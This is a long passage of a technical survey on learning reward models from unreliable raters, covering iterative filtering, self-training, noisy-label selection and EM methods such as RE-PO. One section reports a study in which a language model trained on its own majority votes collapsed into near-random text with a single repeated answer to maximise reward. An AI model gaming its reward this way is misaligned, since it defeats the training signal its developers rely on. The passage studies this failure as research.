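The five-rater example is a case of the first kind, and signed trust wouldn't fix it. The biased raters are right on 70 percent of items, so they deserve positive trust overall. A single number per rater can't represent someone who is reliable on ordinary items but wrong whenever length favors the worse response. Reversing a rater's labels recovers information only if the rater is wrong most of the time. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who reversed a quarter of their answers at random, the learned trust was mildly positive,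 and when the rater reversed half, it was near zero. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work.

TriTrust-PBRL works well in full training when most raters are reliable. Hosseini and colleagues added it to PEBBLE, an established method that alternates between training a policy and asking for comparisons, and used three reliable raters and one adversarial one. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for a policy trained on the true reward. Plain PEBBLE stayed near zero, and the best of the other robust methods reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. On a running task, its return was about 800, compared with at most 570 for the alternatives. The margins shrank when a noisy rater replaced the adversarial one. The adversarial comparison favors TriTrust-PBRL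 because the competing methods look for individual bad labels and were not designed for a rater who is consistently wrong.

A walking task with five raters shows how much reversal can recover. With two reliable and three noisy raters, the return after 500 comparisons was 263. With an adversarial rater in place of one noisy rater, it was 533. This advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Where adversarial raters dominated, more labels didn't bring the improvement seen elsewhere. All the raters were simulated, and each kept the same tendency throughout. Their comparisons never overlapped, so the theorem doesn't apply to these runs, and only the shared reward model connected one rater's labels with another's.

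### One fixed point or several

Researchers have studied the same feedback loop in online ratings under the name iterative filtering. A website has votes from many people on many items. It computes each item's reputation as a weighted average of its votes, then computes each rater's weight from the distance between their votes and those reputations. It repeats both steps on the same votes until the weights and reputations stop changing. The weights have then reached a fixed point, where the reputations they produce lead back to the same weights. The starting weights can determine the result if there are several fixed points, but they don't matter if there is only one and the process converges.

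In general, nothing guarantees a single fixed point. The definition allows several solutions, and even endless cycles, as de Kerchove and Van Dooren, in *Reputation systems and nonnegativity*, point out. They prove uniqueness for one simple rule:

weight = 1 − k × mean squared distance

The condition is that k must be small enough to keep every weight positive, whatever the reputations are. For votes between 0 and 1, any k below 1 is enough. The proof treats each repetition as a step downhill on a surface whose height depends on the reputations. When k is small, the surface is a single bowl, so the steps lead to the same lowest point wherever they start. As k grows, other low points, peaks and saddles appear. De Kerchove and Van Dooren still want a large k because it separates honest from dishonest raters more clearly.

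This rule has the same form as one step of Hao and Duan's update, but iterative filtering calculates the weights from scratch each round, whereas the update multiplies the old weights by the new ones. If a rater's error is similar each round, the update gives them a weight of (1 − α × error)^t after t rounds, which for small steps is close to e^(−αt × error). The effective penalty, αt, therefore increases every round. De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, list an exponential rule like this among the alternatives to their own, but their proof of uniqueness doesn't cover it.

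Suppose the reference is the weighted average of the five raters' labels instead of a vote. Under the simple rule with k just below 1, the careful pair ends up with about 37 percent of the weight from any starting point. Under the exponential rule with a penalty of 15, which α = 0.5 reaches after thirty rounds, there are two stable results. If the pair starts with less than about 74 percent of the weight, its share falls to 0.4 percent, and if it starts with more, its share goes to about 95 percent. With a milder penalty, the starting weights don't affect the result, but the careful pair still gets less than the 40 percent it would have had with equal weights.

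*Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, by Laureti, Moret and colleagues, uses a harsher rule that sets each weight to 1 divided by the squared distance. A rater with nearly all the weight sets the reputations almost alone, so their distance is close to zero and their weight grows further. In the example, either the biased group or any one of the careful raters could take over completely.

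Researchers disagree somewhat about how often this happens. De Kerchove and Van Dooren describe the inverse-distance rule as sensitive to the starting weights. In *Decoding Information from noisy, redundant, and intentionally-distorted sources*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues start with equal weights and say that misleading local solutions rarely occur in their problem. But their main simulations assume that raters' errors are uncorrelated, whereas shared error creates the second solution in the example.

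Several fixed points aren't always a defect. In *A voting system with a fixed point*, de Kerchove and Van Dooren suggest that each could represent a group of people with a coherent opinion. Under such a rule, they say, a small group could keep its standing if it had enough members, whereas their own rule penalizes anyone far from the consensus. A rule with several fixed points would suit questions of taste, but for comparisons with a right answer, the fixed points would at most show the developer that the raters fall into camps.

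The tests of iterative filtering show the same dependence on the majority as the robot experiments. De Kerchove and Van Dooren took 100,000 movie ratings from 943 people and added 237 spammers, who gave the lowest rating to everything except one favorite. The spammers changed the movies' reputations by a total of 267 points under iterative filtering, compared with 638 under plain averaging. But the spammers were only a fifth of the raters, and de Kerchove and Van Dooren acknowledge that coordinated cheaters can shift an item's reputation if they outnumber its honest raters.

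A fixed outside judgement can also ensure that repeated updates reach the same solution from any starting point. *TrustFlow* (2026) describes a system for rating AI agents by their interactions that mixes a constant prior into every update. The paper gives a proof sketch that the gap between any two starting points shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update, as long as the rule for passing on reputation never magnifies differences. With a factor of 0.85, less than 4 percent of the gap would remain after twenty updates. A majority vote does not meet the condition on magnifying differences, because a tiny change in weight can reverse the outcome. Even when the condition holds, a poor prior leads every starting point to the same poor result.

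### Restarting the fit

A developer can test whether the final weights depend on how training started. This requires no new labels. The developer refits the reward model and the weights several times on the same data, with different random seeds, label orders and starting weights, and then compares the final weights. Small differences are normal, but a rater or group with a large share of the weight in some runs and almost none in others is a warning sign. It also helps to compare the models' verdicts on a common set of pairs, since different weights matter most where they change a verdict.

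The starting weights need to vary the most. In the original five-rater example, equal starting weights always give the biased raters 60 percent of the total, so changing the seeds and label orders would produce the same result each time and the test would detect nothing. If the developer instead draws the starting weights at random, with every division of the total equally likely, the careful pair starts with more than half in about 31 percent of runs, and those runs end with the careful raters in control. The chance that ten random restarts would all favor the biased raters is only about 2 percent.

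Label order matters when the labels arrive in batches. If the first batch comes mostly from like-minded raters, their shared habits shape the model that is then used to score everyone else. A run that begins with a different batch may converge to a different model, even from the same starting weights.

When restarts disagree, the developer knows that the labels alone didn't determine the weights, but not which weights are right. Choosing the most common result would be a mistake, since about 69 percent of the random restarts in the example favor the biased raters. With three reliable raters and one noisy one, 82 percent of the runs from a large random start didn't produce the right ranking. Known answers for a few of the pairs where the runs differ would be better evidence than the most common result.

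A restart on stored labels also leaves out part of the loop. In live training, an early error changes the policy, which changes the responses that people later compare. Hosseini and colleagues note that errors in the learned reward affect future training data in this way. Refitting can't recover the comparisons that the developers would have collected with a different early model.

Restarts also cannot expose an error that every run shares. All 200 runs with one reliable and three adversarial raters failed from the zero start, so a developer comparing them would have seen consistent results and no sign of trouble. Laureti and colleagues show the same limit algebraically. If each rater has a constant scoring error, adding the same amount to every rater's error shifts all the estimates by that amount but leaves the weights unchanged. Yu and colleagues remark that when all ratings lean in the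 same direction, they form a new consensus, and the truth cannot be recovered from the ratings alone. If all five raters preferred longer responses, no starting weights could favor an unbiased rater, and every restart would reproduce the preference.

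## Confirmation bias in self-training and noisy-label learning

The loop that locks in rater weights resembles self-training, an older method in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou et al., 2021) traces such methods back to 1965. Researchers have since identified some of the conditions under which self-training corrects a model's early errors and some under which it preserves them.

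Self-training suits problems where labels are expensive and unlabeled data are plentiful. A developer might have a million photographs, of which people have labeled a thousand. The developer trains a model on the thousand, uses it to predict labels for the rest, called pseudo-labels, then trains again on those predictions and repeats. Many versions accept only confident predictions at first and add less certain ones later.

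Self-training uses a model's current predictions as labels for training its next version. Rater scoring uses the reward model's current predictions to weight each rater's labels in training the next version. In both cases, a mistake in the current model makes the next one more likely to repeat it.

Rater scoring is safer than self-training in one respect, because raters keep supplying human labels that can contradict the model. In the five-rater example, the careful pair still contradicts the model on most of the items it gets wrong, and a developer can look at those contradictions however little weight they have. Pseudo-labels can't contradict the model that produced them, so any correction must come from the original labeled examples or the structure of the data. But rater scoring is also cruder, because a rater's weight applies to everything that person labels, whereas self-training accepts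 or rejects one label at a time. A careful rater who disagrees with the model about long responses loses influence over all the other comparisons too.

### Pseudo-labels on photographs

A neural network trained on a wrong pseudo-label can learn to reproduce it. If it does, it repeats the mistake with more confidence. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias and say it produces a model that tends to resist change.

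They studied it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They kept the labels of either 4,000 or 500 images and trained a network on those for ten passes. They then trained it on the whole set, updating the pseudo-labels after every pass. The table gives the share of images the network misclassified under four versions of this procedure.

| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
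|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Mixup and at least 16 labeled images | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained only on the labeled images had test errors of about 44 percent with 500 labels and 19 percent with 4,000. The comparison is loose, because these networks were tested on different images and had some extra regularization, but it suggests that plain pseudo-labels helped when the starting model was fairly good and made things worse when it was poor.

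Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. If a blend is 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog, its label is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. This discourages the network from becoming very confident about any image, including those with wrong pseudo-labels. Arazo and colleagues found that the network's certainty on the images it got wrong rose sharply in plain training and less with mixup.

The minimum number of labeled images per batch addresses a different problem. The network learned from batches of 100 images, and with 500 labels, a batch contained only about one labeled image. Enforcing a minimum repeated the labeled images more often, which gave the network a steady supply of correct answers. But raising the minimum from 16 to 64 increased the error with 500 labels from 13.7 to 19.4 percent.

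How well these remedies worked also depended on the network. With 500 labels and both remedies, another common design, a Wide ResNet, still had an error of 29.5 percent because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labeled images. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training and adding more variation to the images reduced the error to 10.9 percent.

Mixup provides no information about which pseudo-labels are wrong. The labeled images do, and with 500 labels, repeating them more often cut the error that remained under mixup by more than half. The nearest counterpart to mixup in rater scoring is a smaller step size, which slows the rate at which a careful rater loses weight but doesn't reverse the loss.

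### Labeled data that correct the teacher

Labeled examples can also be used to improve the pseudo-labels themselves. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, use two networks, a teacher that produces pseudo-labels and a student that learns from them. In the usual arrangement the teacher is fixed, so the student inherits its mistakes. Pham and colleagues update the teacher as well, in three steps:

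1. The teacher labels a batch of images, and the student takes one training step on those labels.
2. The updated student classifies a batch of images whose true labels are known, which gives its loss.
3. The teacher's parameters move in the direction that would have made the student's loss lower.

The teacher thus improves according to the effect of its labels on a student, and known answers measure that effect.

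Pham and colleagues illustrate the difference with 2,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, with only three labeled points in each. A network trained on those six points classified them correctly but drew its boundary across both crescents. A student that learned from this network's pseudo-labels misclassified half the data, including some of the six labeled points. With the corrected teacher, the student found the right boundary much more often.

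On photographs from CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labels, the method classified 96.1 percent of test images correctly, compared with 94.5 percent for UDA, which Pham and colleagues also used in training the teacher. On the much larger ImageNet, with a tenth of the images labeled, the figures were 73.9 and 68.1 percent. Some of the gain may come from the student's final round of training on the labeled images rather than from the feedback.

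A developer could apply the same idea to raters by choosing weights that improve the reward model's performance on comparisons that have trusted answers. A rater who often contradicted the model would then gain weight if training on their labels made the model more accurate.

### Selecting labels by their loss

Noisy-label learning is closer to rater scoring than self-training is, because every example already has a label and the task is to find the wrong ones. A common method, small-loss selection, trains only on the examples with the lowest loss, which are those whose labels the model assigns the highest probability. This in effect scores each label by its agreement with the model.

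A model trained on wrong labels can still find them. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) explains that networks fit clean, easy patterns in the first passes through the data and memorize individual wrong labels later. Thousands of correctly labeled images of trucks push a network in a similar direction, while random mistakes push it in many directions and largely cancel out. Wrong labels therefore tend to have high losses early in training. Once the network has memorized them, their losses fall, and high loss can no longer be used to find them. Han and colleagues saw this effect in ordinary training on handwritten digits, where accuracy on new images rose to a high level and then gradually fell.

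If a network that selects its own training labels keeps a wrong label and learns it, that label's loss falls, and the network becomes more likely to keep it next time. Co-teaching tries to break this loop with two networks that start from different random weights. In each batch, each network picks the labels with the smallest losses, and the other network trains on them. Both networks use every label at first, then drop a growing share over the first ten passes through the data, until that share equals the share of labels that are wrong.

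Because the networks start with different weights, they make partly different mistakes, and Han and colleagues expected each to filter out some of the other's. To test this, they corrupted labels in CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on correctly labeled images. The one-network method in the table is a version of MentorNet, an earlier system.

| Wrong labels | No selection | One network | Co-teaching |
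|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, always the same other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

When half the labels are wrong but spread over nine classes, each wrong class gets less than 6 percent of the labels, so the true class is still easy to identify. It is much harder to identify when a single wrong class gets 45 percent and the true class 55, and in that case the second network added more than 14 points. The gain was smaller with the same kind of corruption on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Co-teaching reached 34.8 percent accuracy, compared with 31.6 percent for one network selecting alone and 32.0 percent with no selection.

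Han and colleagues gave the method the fraction of labels that were wrong, which a developer normally doesn't know. Accuracy depended heavily on this number. With 45 percent of the handwritten-digit labels switched to one other class, accuracy was 87.6 percent when the method dropped 45 percent of the labels, 97.9 percent when it dropped 1.25 times as many, and 69.5 percent when it dropped 1.5 times as many.

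### Errors that follow a simple rule

Small-loss selection requires the model to be reliable enough already that low-loss labels are correct, as Han and colleagues and *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) both point out. The model can meet this condition early in training if the labeling mistakes are random, but it may not if they are systematic, because systematic mistakes form a pattern it can learn. For example, a reward model may well learn "choose the longer response" before it learns subtler signs of quality, because the rule is easy.

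In the five-rater example, 64 percent of the raters' labels are wrong on the 30 percent of items where length favors the worse response. If the model can tell these items from ordinary ones and has learned the average label for each kind, a wrong label on a length-biased item has a loss of 0.45 and a correct one has a loss of 1.02. Among these items, small-loss selection would therefore discard the correct labels first.

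Overall, 22 percent of the labels are wrong. If the developer drops the 22 percent with the highest losses, as Co-teaching would, the share of wrong labels falls to 14 percent, but no correct labels remain on the length-biased items. The next model will give the wrong answer on those items with near certainty.

Adding a second network and exchanging labels would not prevent this. The exchange removes errors that differ between the networks, but here both would learn the same preference from the same data. Held-out models have a similar problem, because they remove a rater's own influence but keep a bias the rater shares with others.

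The Co-teaching experiments provide only indirect evidence on this point. Even when Han and colleagues gave all the mislabeled images in a class the same wrong label, they chose those images at random and left most labels correct. They note that if more than half of the labels were switched this way, no method could learn the right answers without additional assumptions. More than half of the labels on the length-biased items are wrong.

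### When self-training improves a model

Theoretical work gives more exact conditions for escaping a poor start. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, study two classes of examples generated by

example = y × X × μ + σ × noise

Here y is the class, either 1 or −1, and μ is the direction in which the classes differ. X is a positive random number that sets how far an example lies from the boundary between the classes, and σ sets the amount of noise. A linear classifier is a direction β, and it assigns each example to a class according to which side of the boundary the example falls on. The best possible direction is μ.

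Oymak and Gulcu prove that self-training can leave a classifier's predictions unchanged, even when the classifier labels an unlimited number of examples and least squares fits a new classifier to these pseudo-labels. When X is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and so can come arbitrarily close to zero, the new classifier's direction is a multiple of the old one and every prediction stays the same. This holds even if uncertain pseudo-labels are rejected.

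This happens because the two classes touch and together form a single bell-shaped cloud, whose shape doesn't show where one class ends and the other begins. For data like this, multiplying each example by its pseudo-label and averaging the results gives a vector proportional to Σβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the data vary in each direction. Least squares multiplies this vector by the inverse of Σ, which leaves a multiple of β.

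A margin, meaning a gap between the classes, changes the result. Oymak and Gulcu assume that X always exceeds some positive number and prove a lower bound on how well the new direction matches μ. The bound grows exponentially with the square of the starting correlation, so small differences in that correlation can change the bound a lot. In the simplest case, where X always equals 1 and σ is 0.2, one round raises a starting correlation of 0.6 with μ to at least 0.97. Starting from 0.5, the guaranteed value is only 0.64, and from 0.4 the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

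Regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, can help even without a margin. If training stops after one step instead of continuing to the least-squares solution, the direction of β moves toward μ. Oymak and Gulcu measure alignment by the cotangent of the angle between β and μ, and each round multiplies this cotangent by 1 + 1/σ². With σ equal to 1, a classifier that starts 60 degrees from μ is 41 degrees away after one round and 23 degrees after two.

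This improvement depends on the data varying most in the direction that separates the classes, which happens to be true in this model. If they varied more in an irrelevant direction, stopping early would tend to pull the classifier that way. Oymak and Gulcu give a related example in which the classes differ from left to right but a wider gap separates the top of the data from the bottom. Self-training without labels should split the data at the wider gap and therefore find the wrong classes. Preference data could have this structure if responses differed more clearly in length than in quality.

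Fresh data also help. In simulations with 20 labeled examples in 400 dimensions, three rounds that each used new unlabeled examples could do noticeably better than twenty rounds on the same examples. The three rounds used more data in total, but Oymak and Gulcu also think that repeated training on one dataset leads to a poor fixed point, which new examples make it possible to escape. Raters who label new comparisons every round provide fresh data too, but if the same raters are biased, their new labels would reduce random error and leave the bias in place.

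### How weak a start can be

Frei and colleagues prove a stronger result for two well-behaved clusters. If the starting classifier's error is below a certain constant, self-training with enough unlabeled examples brings it as close as desired to the best possible classifier. The number of examples needed grows with the number of dimensions and the accuracy required. They call the starting classifier a weak learner because the constant doesn't depend on the accuracy required.

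However, "weak" is misleading in practice. The constant depends on the shape of the clusters, but it is at most about 0.4 percent for any shape that satisfies the theorem's conditions, and at most about 0.16 percent for bell-shaped clusters. The guarantee therefore covers only starting classifiers that are right more than 99.5 percent of the time. Constants in such proofs are often much stricter than necessary, so a worse start may succeed, but the theorem does not cover a first reward model that is right on 70 percent of comparisons.

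Frei and colleagues summarize an earlier theorem that is closer to the problem of biased raters. It shows that when some features of the data determine the class and others are spurious, self-training learns to ignore the spurious ones if the starting classifier doesn't rely on them much. A reward model that has already learned to prefer longer responses doesn't meet this condition.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, extend the theory to neural networks. They define the neighbors of an example as those that small changes can turn it into, such as slight alterations of a photograph. Training then penalizes a model for giving different labels to neighbors. Their result requires two properties:

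- **Expansion.** Any small set of examples within a class has a neighborhood at least c times as large as the set.
- **Separation.** Very few examples have neighbors in another class.

Suppose c is 9 and the starting model mislabels 10 percent of each class. The neighborhood of its mistakes is at least nine times as large as the mistakes themselves, so most of those neighbors have correct labels. A model that has to label neighbors alike can fit the majority only by overruling the mistakes. The theorem bounds the new error by

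new error ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × old error + 2c / (c − 1) × share of examples near another class

If the last share is negligible, the error falls from 10 percent to at most 2.5 percent. The conditions allow the starting model to be wrong on almost a third of any class. But c must be greater than 3 and cannot exceed 1 divided by the error rate in the worst class, so with an error rate of 30 percent, the guaranteed improvement is small, from 30 percent to about 26 percent.

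The five-rater example would just satisfy the limit on errors if the mistakes were spread evenly over the classes, but it would probably fail the expansion condition. The mistakes make up 30 percent of the items, so their neighborhood would have to cover more than 90 percent. Small changes of wording rarely alter which response is longer, so the neighbors of a length-biased comparison are mostly length-biased too, and their wrong labels would reinforce one another.

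A developer can choose which changes count as small, though. Counting padding or trimming that leaves a response's content unchanged would give the length-biased comparisons neighbors that the model judges correctly. Wei and colleagues argue more generally that stronger alterations of the data increase expansion and improve the bound. Padding and trimming work against length bias only because the developer already suspects it and knows that padding shouldn't change which response is better.

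### Language models that vote on their own answers

Researchers have also used self-training to improve language models at mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without showing it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer served as the pseudo-label, and each solution received a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely.

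This worked well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of the sets, its best performance matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75 percent of the performance achieved with correct answers. Accuracy roughly doubled in all three cases.

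On DAPO, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as the reward suddenly rose. When Shafayat and colleagues read the solutions, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Majority voting rewards agreement among a model's answers, so a model that always gives the same answer gets the maximum reward. The model also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two passes.

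The model didn't collapse when it trained on only 30 problems. The strength of each update depends on how far a solution's reward is from the average reward for that problem. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average is 0.625, so training strengthens those 20 and weakens the other 12. Once all 32 agree, every difference is zero and learning stops. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set reaches this point before it finds a shortcut, whereas one trained on a large set keeps encountering problems where giving the same answer to every problem would increase its reward. New data thus made this loop less stable, although they helped Oymak and Gulcu's linear classifiers.

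A rater-scoring loop is less prone to this failure because human labels still distinguish one response from another, so a reward model can't match all of its raters' labels by giving every response the same score. The loop does share the more general danger that measured agreement can keep rising after it stops tracking accuracy. In the five-rater example, the weighted agreement between raters and model rose steadily over the ten rounds while the model's accuracy stayed at 70 percent.

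Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked. To find the peak, they set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the correct answers to measure accuracy. The peak came at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so a small sample was enough.

They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without correct answers by choosing those on which the model's solutions agreed most often. Accuracy held up through three passes and reached about the same level as training on the full set with correct answers. The same selection would be less useful against biased raters. In the five-rater example, when all five raters agree, their label is right more than 99 percent of the time. But the longer response is the better one in almost all of these comparisons, so a model could still learn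 from them that longer is better.

The remaining method was to take the pseudo-labels from a fixed checkpoint, a saved version of the model that doesn't change during training. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on all the problems in advance and stored the winning answers. Training against these answers was stable and performed about as well as the best results with continually updated votes. Some of the stored answers were wrong and stayed wrong, but the model could no longer earn a higher reward by changing them. This is also a reason to score raters against a frozen reward model, though any bias in that model stays in place too.

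## Estimating the model and the raters' reliability together

Joint estimation keeps updating the reward model instead of freezing it, and treats the feedback loop as a statistical problem. The true preference on each pair, the model's scores and the raters' reliabilities are all unknowns, and the developer looks for the combination that makes the observed labels most probable.

There is a good case for estimating the model and the raters' reliability together, even though each depends on the other. Statisticians often estimate such unknowns from the same data, usually with expectation–maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene applied in 1979 to observers whose error rates were unknown. The expectation step uses the current estimates to compute the probability that each label is correct. The maximization step then re-estimates the model and the reliabilities, using those probabilities as weights.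 A full round never makes the observed labels less probable under the estimates. EM also handles uncertainty better than an agreement score, because contradicting a label that the model gives only a 55 percent probability lowers a rater's estimated reliability very little.

### A classifier as the second opinion

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per item. With only one, it has nothing to compare the label with, so it rates every rater perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, filled this gap with a classifier trained on the same labels. Their method, model-bootstrapped EM, has four steps:

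1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
2. Treat its predictions as the true answers, and estimate how often each rater gives each label for each true answer.
3. Use these error rates to compute how probable each possible answer is, given the labels.
4. Retrain the classifier with those probabilities as weights, then return to step 2.

If a rater is right 80 percent of the time on a two-way question, their label counts 0.8 toward the answer they gave and 0.2 toward the other. Step 2 scores raters by their agreement with a model fitted to their own labels. Khetan and colleagues expect a classifier that resists noise to agree more often with a rater who is always right than with one who guesses.

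Two rounds of training the classifier and estimating the raters' error rates are provably enough to bring the classifier close to the best one available and the estimated error rates close to the true ones. The proof covers questions with two possible answers. It assumes that raters are right more than half the time on average and that a rater's chance of error depends only on the item's true answer. Each round must also use fresh examples, so that the classifier is never used to check the labels it was trained on.

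With five raters and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires at least 36,000 labels from each rater. The bound on the error in a rater's estimated reliability also never falls below sixteen times the best classifier's error rate. If that classifier is wrong 1 percent of the time, the estimate could still be off by 16 percentage points.

The method did better in experiments than these constants suggest. On CIFAR-10, with one label per image from simulated raters who were either always right or guessing, it came close to a method that knew each rater's true error rates. The gains were smaller on real labels from MS-COCO, where about nine people marked the objects in each photograph. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.433 with majority voting, 0.447 with ordinary EM and 0.451 with model-bootstrapped EM, while training on the dataset's final labels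 gave 0.512. The classifier helped more when Khetan and colleagues kept fewer labels per photograph.

### How RE-PO judges a label

RE-PO applies the same idea to preference training. Cao and colleagues give each rater a reliability, the probability that their label matches the true preference. Let p be the probability that the current policy assigns to the rater's choice. The expectation step computes a confidence that the label is correct:

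confidence = (p × reliability) / (p × reliability + (1 − p) × (1 − reliability))

The numerator is the probability that the chosen response is better and the rater reported it correctly. The denominator adds the probability that the rejected response is better and the rater made a mistake, which would produce the same label.

The maximization step trains the policy on both possible answers, weighting the rater's choice by the confidence and the opposite choice by 1 − confidence. In the DPO version, each label therefore changes the difference in scores in proportion to confidence − p, rather than 1 − p as in ordinary DPO. The table shows the effect for a rater whose reliability is 0.6.

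| Policy's probability for the label | Confidence | Pull in ordinary DPO | Pull in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

When the policy gives the label a probability of 0.5, the confidence equals the rater's reliability. Once the policy has learned to give the label a probability of 0.95, the confidence rises to about 0.97. The largest change is for labels to which the policy gives a low probability, which have the most influence on training in ordinary DPO and almost none in RE-PO.

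With DPO, the algebra implies that RE-PO still trains the model toward a suspicious label, but with less weight, as long as the rater's reliability is above one half. Cao and colleagues describe a very low confidence as reversing the direction of training, but with DPO this happens only for labels from raters whose reliability is below one half.

The rater's new reliability is the average confidence in their labels. If a rater gave only the three labels in the table, their reliability would fall from 0.60 to about 0.55. In practice, RE-PO updates reliabilities after every small batch, usually moving each one a tenth of the way toward the batch average.

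*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also applies EM to pairwise comparisons, but it models unreliable raters differently from RE-PO. It multiplies the difference in scores by a parameter for each rater, as TriTrust-PBRL does, so an unreliable rater errs mostly on close calls. This suits raters who have trouble seeing small differences. In RE-PO, a rater with a reliability of 0.9 errs on a tenth of even the most obvious pairs, which suits inattention better.

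### What perfect calibration assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring a rater's estimated reliability to its true value from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the model doesn't change and is perfectly calibrated, which here has the stronger than usual meaning that its probability matches the true preference probability on each pair. The model must also give a probability other than 1/2 on at least some pairs. Under these conditions, the likelihood of the labels has a single peak as a function of the reliability, and the updates converge to it.

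The theorem therefore shows that a correct model can be used to measure its raters' reliability, but not that labels from raters of unknown reliability can produce a correct model. The proof also assumes that a rater's reliability is the same on every pair. Pairs on which the model is undecided don't affect the estimate, so a rater who labels obvious pairs well but guesses on difficult ones may appear reliable on both.

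A simple case shows the connection with the agreement score. Suppose the model gives its preferred response the same probability p, above one half, on every pair. RE-PO's updates then settle at

estimated reliability = (agreement − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

or at 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range. This is the earlier agreement formula solved for the rater's accuracy, with the model's stated confidence in place of its actual accuracy and the covariance set to zero.

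In the five-rater example, the model is right on 70 percent of items. If its confidence is also 0.7, the careful raters' agreement of 0.66 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.90, which is correct. If the model were overconfident, at 0.9, the estimate would fall to 0.70. But even with a confidence of 0.7, the biased raters' estimate is 1.75, which is capped at 1, although their actual accuracy is 0.70. Matching the model's confidence to its overall accuracy therefore keeps raters from being penalized for contradicting a fallible model, but still rewards them for sharing its mistakes.

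### RE-PO in practice

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with DPO and three related methods, IPO, SimPO and CPO. They trained two small open-weight language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judge compares each answer with a reference answer. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Label smoothing, a simpler remedy, treats every label as equally uncertain.

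| Training method | Mistral: standard | Mistral: smoothing | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama: standard | Llama: smoothing | Llama: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat standard training in all eight cases, though label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. But these runs don't test whether RE-PO can distinguish good raters from bad ones. The datasets don't record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one virtual rater. Every label therefore has the same reliability, and RE-PO's confidence in a label varies only with the probability the policy assigns to it. This is closer to selecting labels by their loss than to weighting raters.

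The size of the gain depends on the settings. DPO on Mistral gained 7 points with a starting reliability of 0.9, but only 2.4 to 2.9 points with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. The two slowest settings for updating reliability still raised the adjusted win rate above that of standard training, but lowered the unadjusted rate from 28.6 percent to 27.8 and 27.2. Cao and colleagues compared the settings on the same benchmark they used for the main results, so the best figures may be somewhat too high.

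MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 identified raters, is a more relevant test. Estimating a reliability for each rater raised the adjusted win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 percent for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 percent for Llama. The gains were similar in size under a second judge model. Most estimated reliabilities ended up close to 1, but some were much lower, even when every rater started at 0.99. These comparisons had no independent answers to check against, so the low scores could belong to careless raters or to raters who rightly disagreed with the policy.

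Estimated reliabilities close to 1 aren't strong evidence of good raters, because the policy used to check the labels is also trained on them. If the policy memorized every label, every rater's estimated reliability would be 1, and the labels would be as probable as the model can make them. In RE-PO, only limits on how closely the policy fits the data, such as a small number of training passes, prevent this.

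To check the estimates, Cao and colleagues treated labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. They added random errors to the labels in copies of a dataset, either for a single simulated rater or for one of two, and trained a very small language model. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. In the two-rater test, the estimate for the noisier rater fell as the errors increased, while the other rater's stayed steady. This is good evidence that RE-PO can recover reliability when errors are random, but the tests didn't cover errors that the raters and the model share.

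Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO may fail if the model starts badly misaligned, because it could be very confident in incorrect labels. They did not observe this failure, but both models in their main runs had already learned to follow instructions and judged many pairs sensibly. A developer whose starting model already has the raters' bias can't count on the same result.

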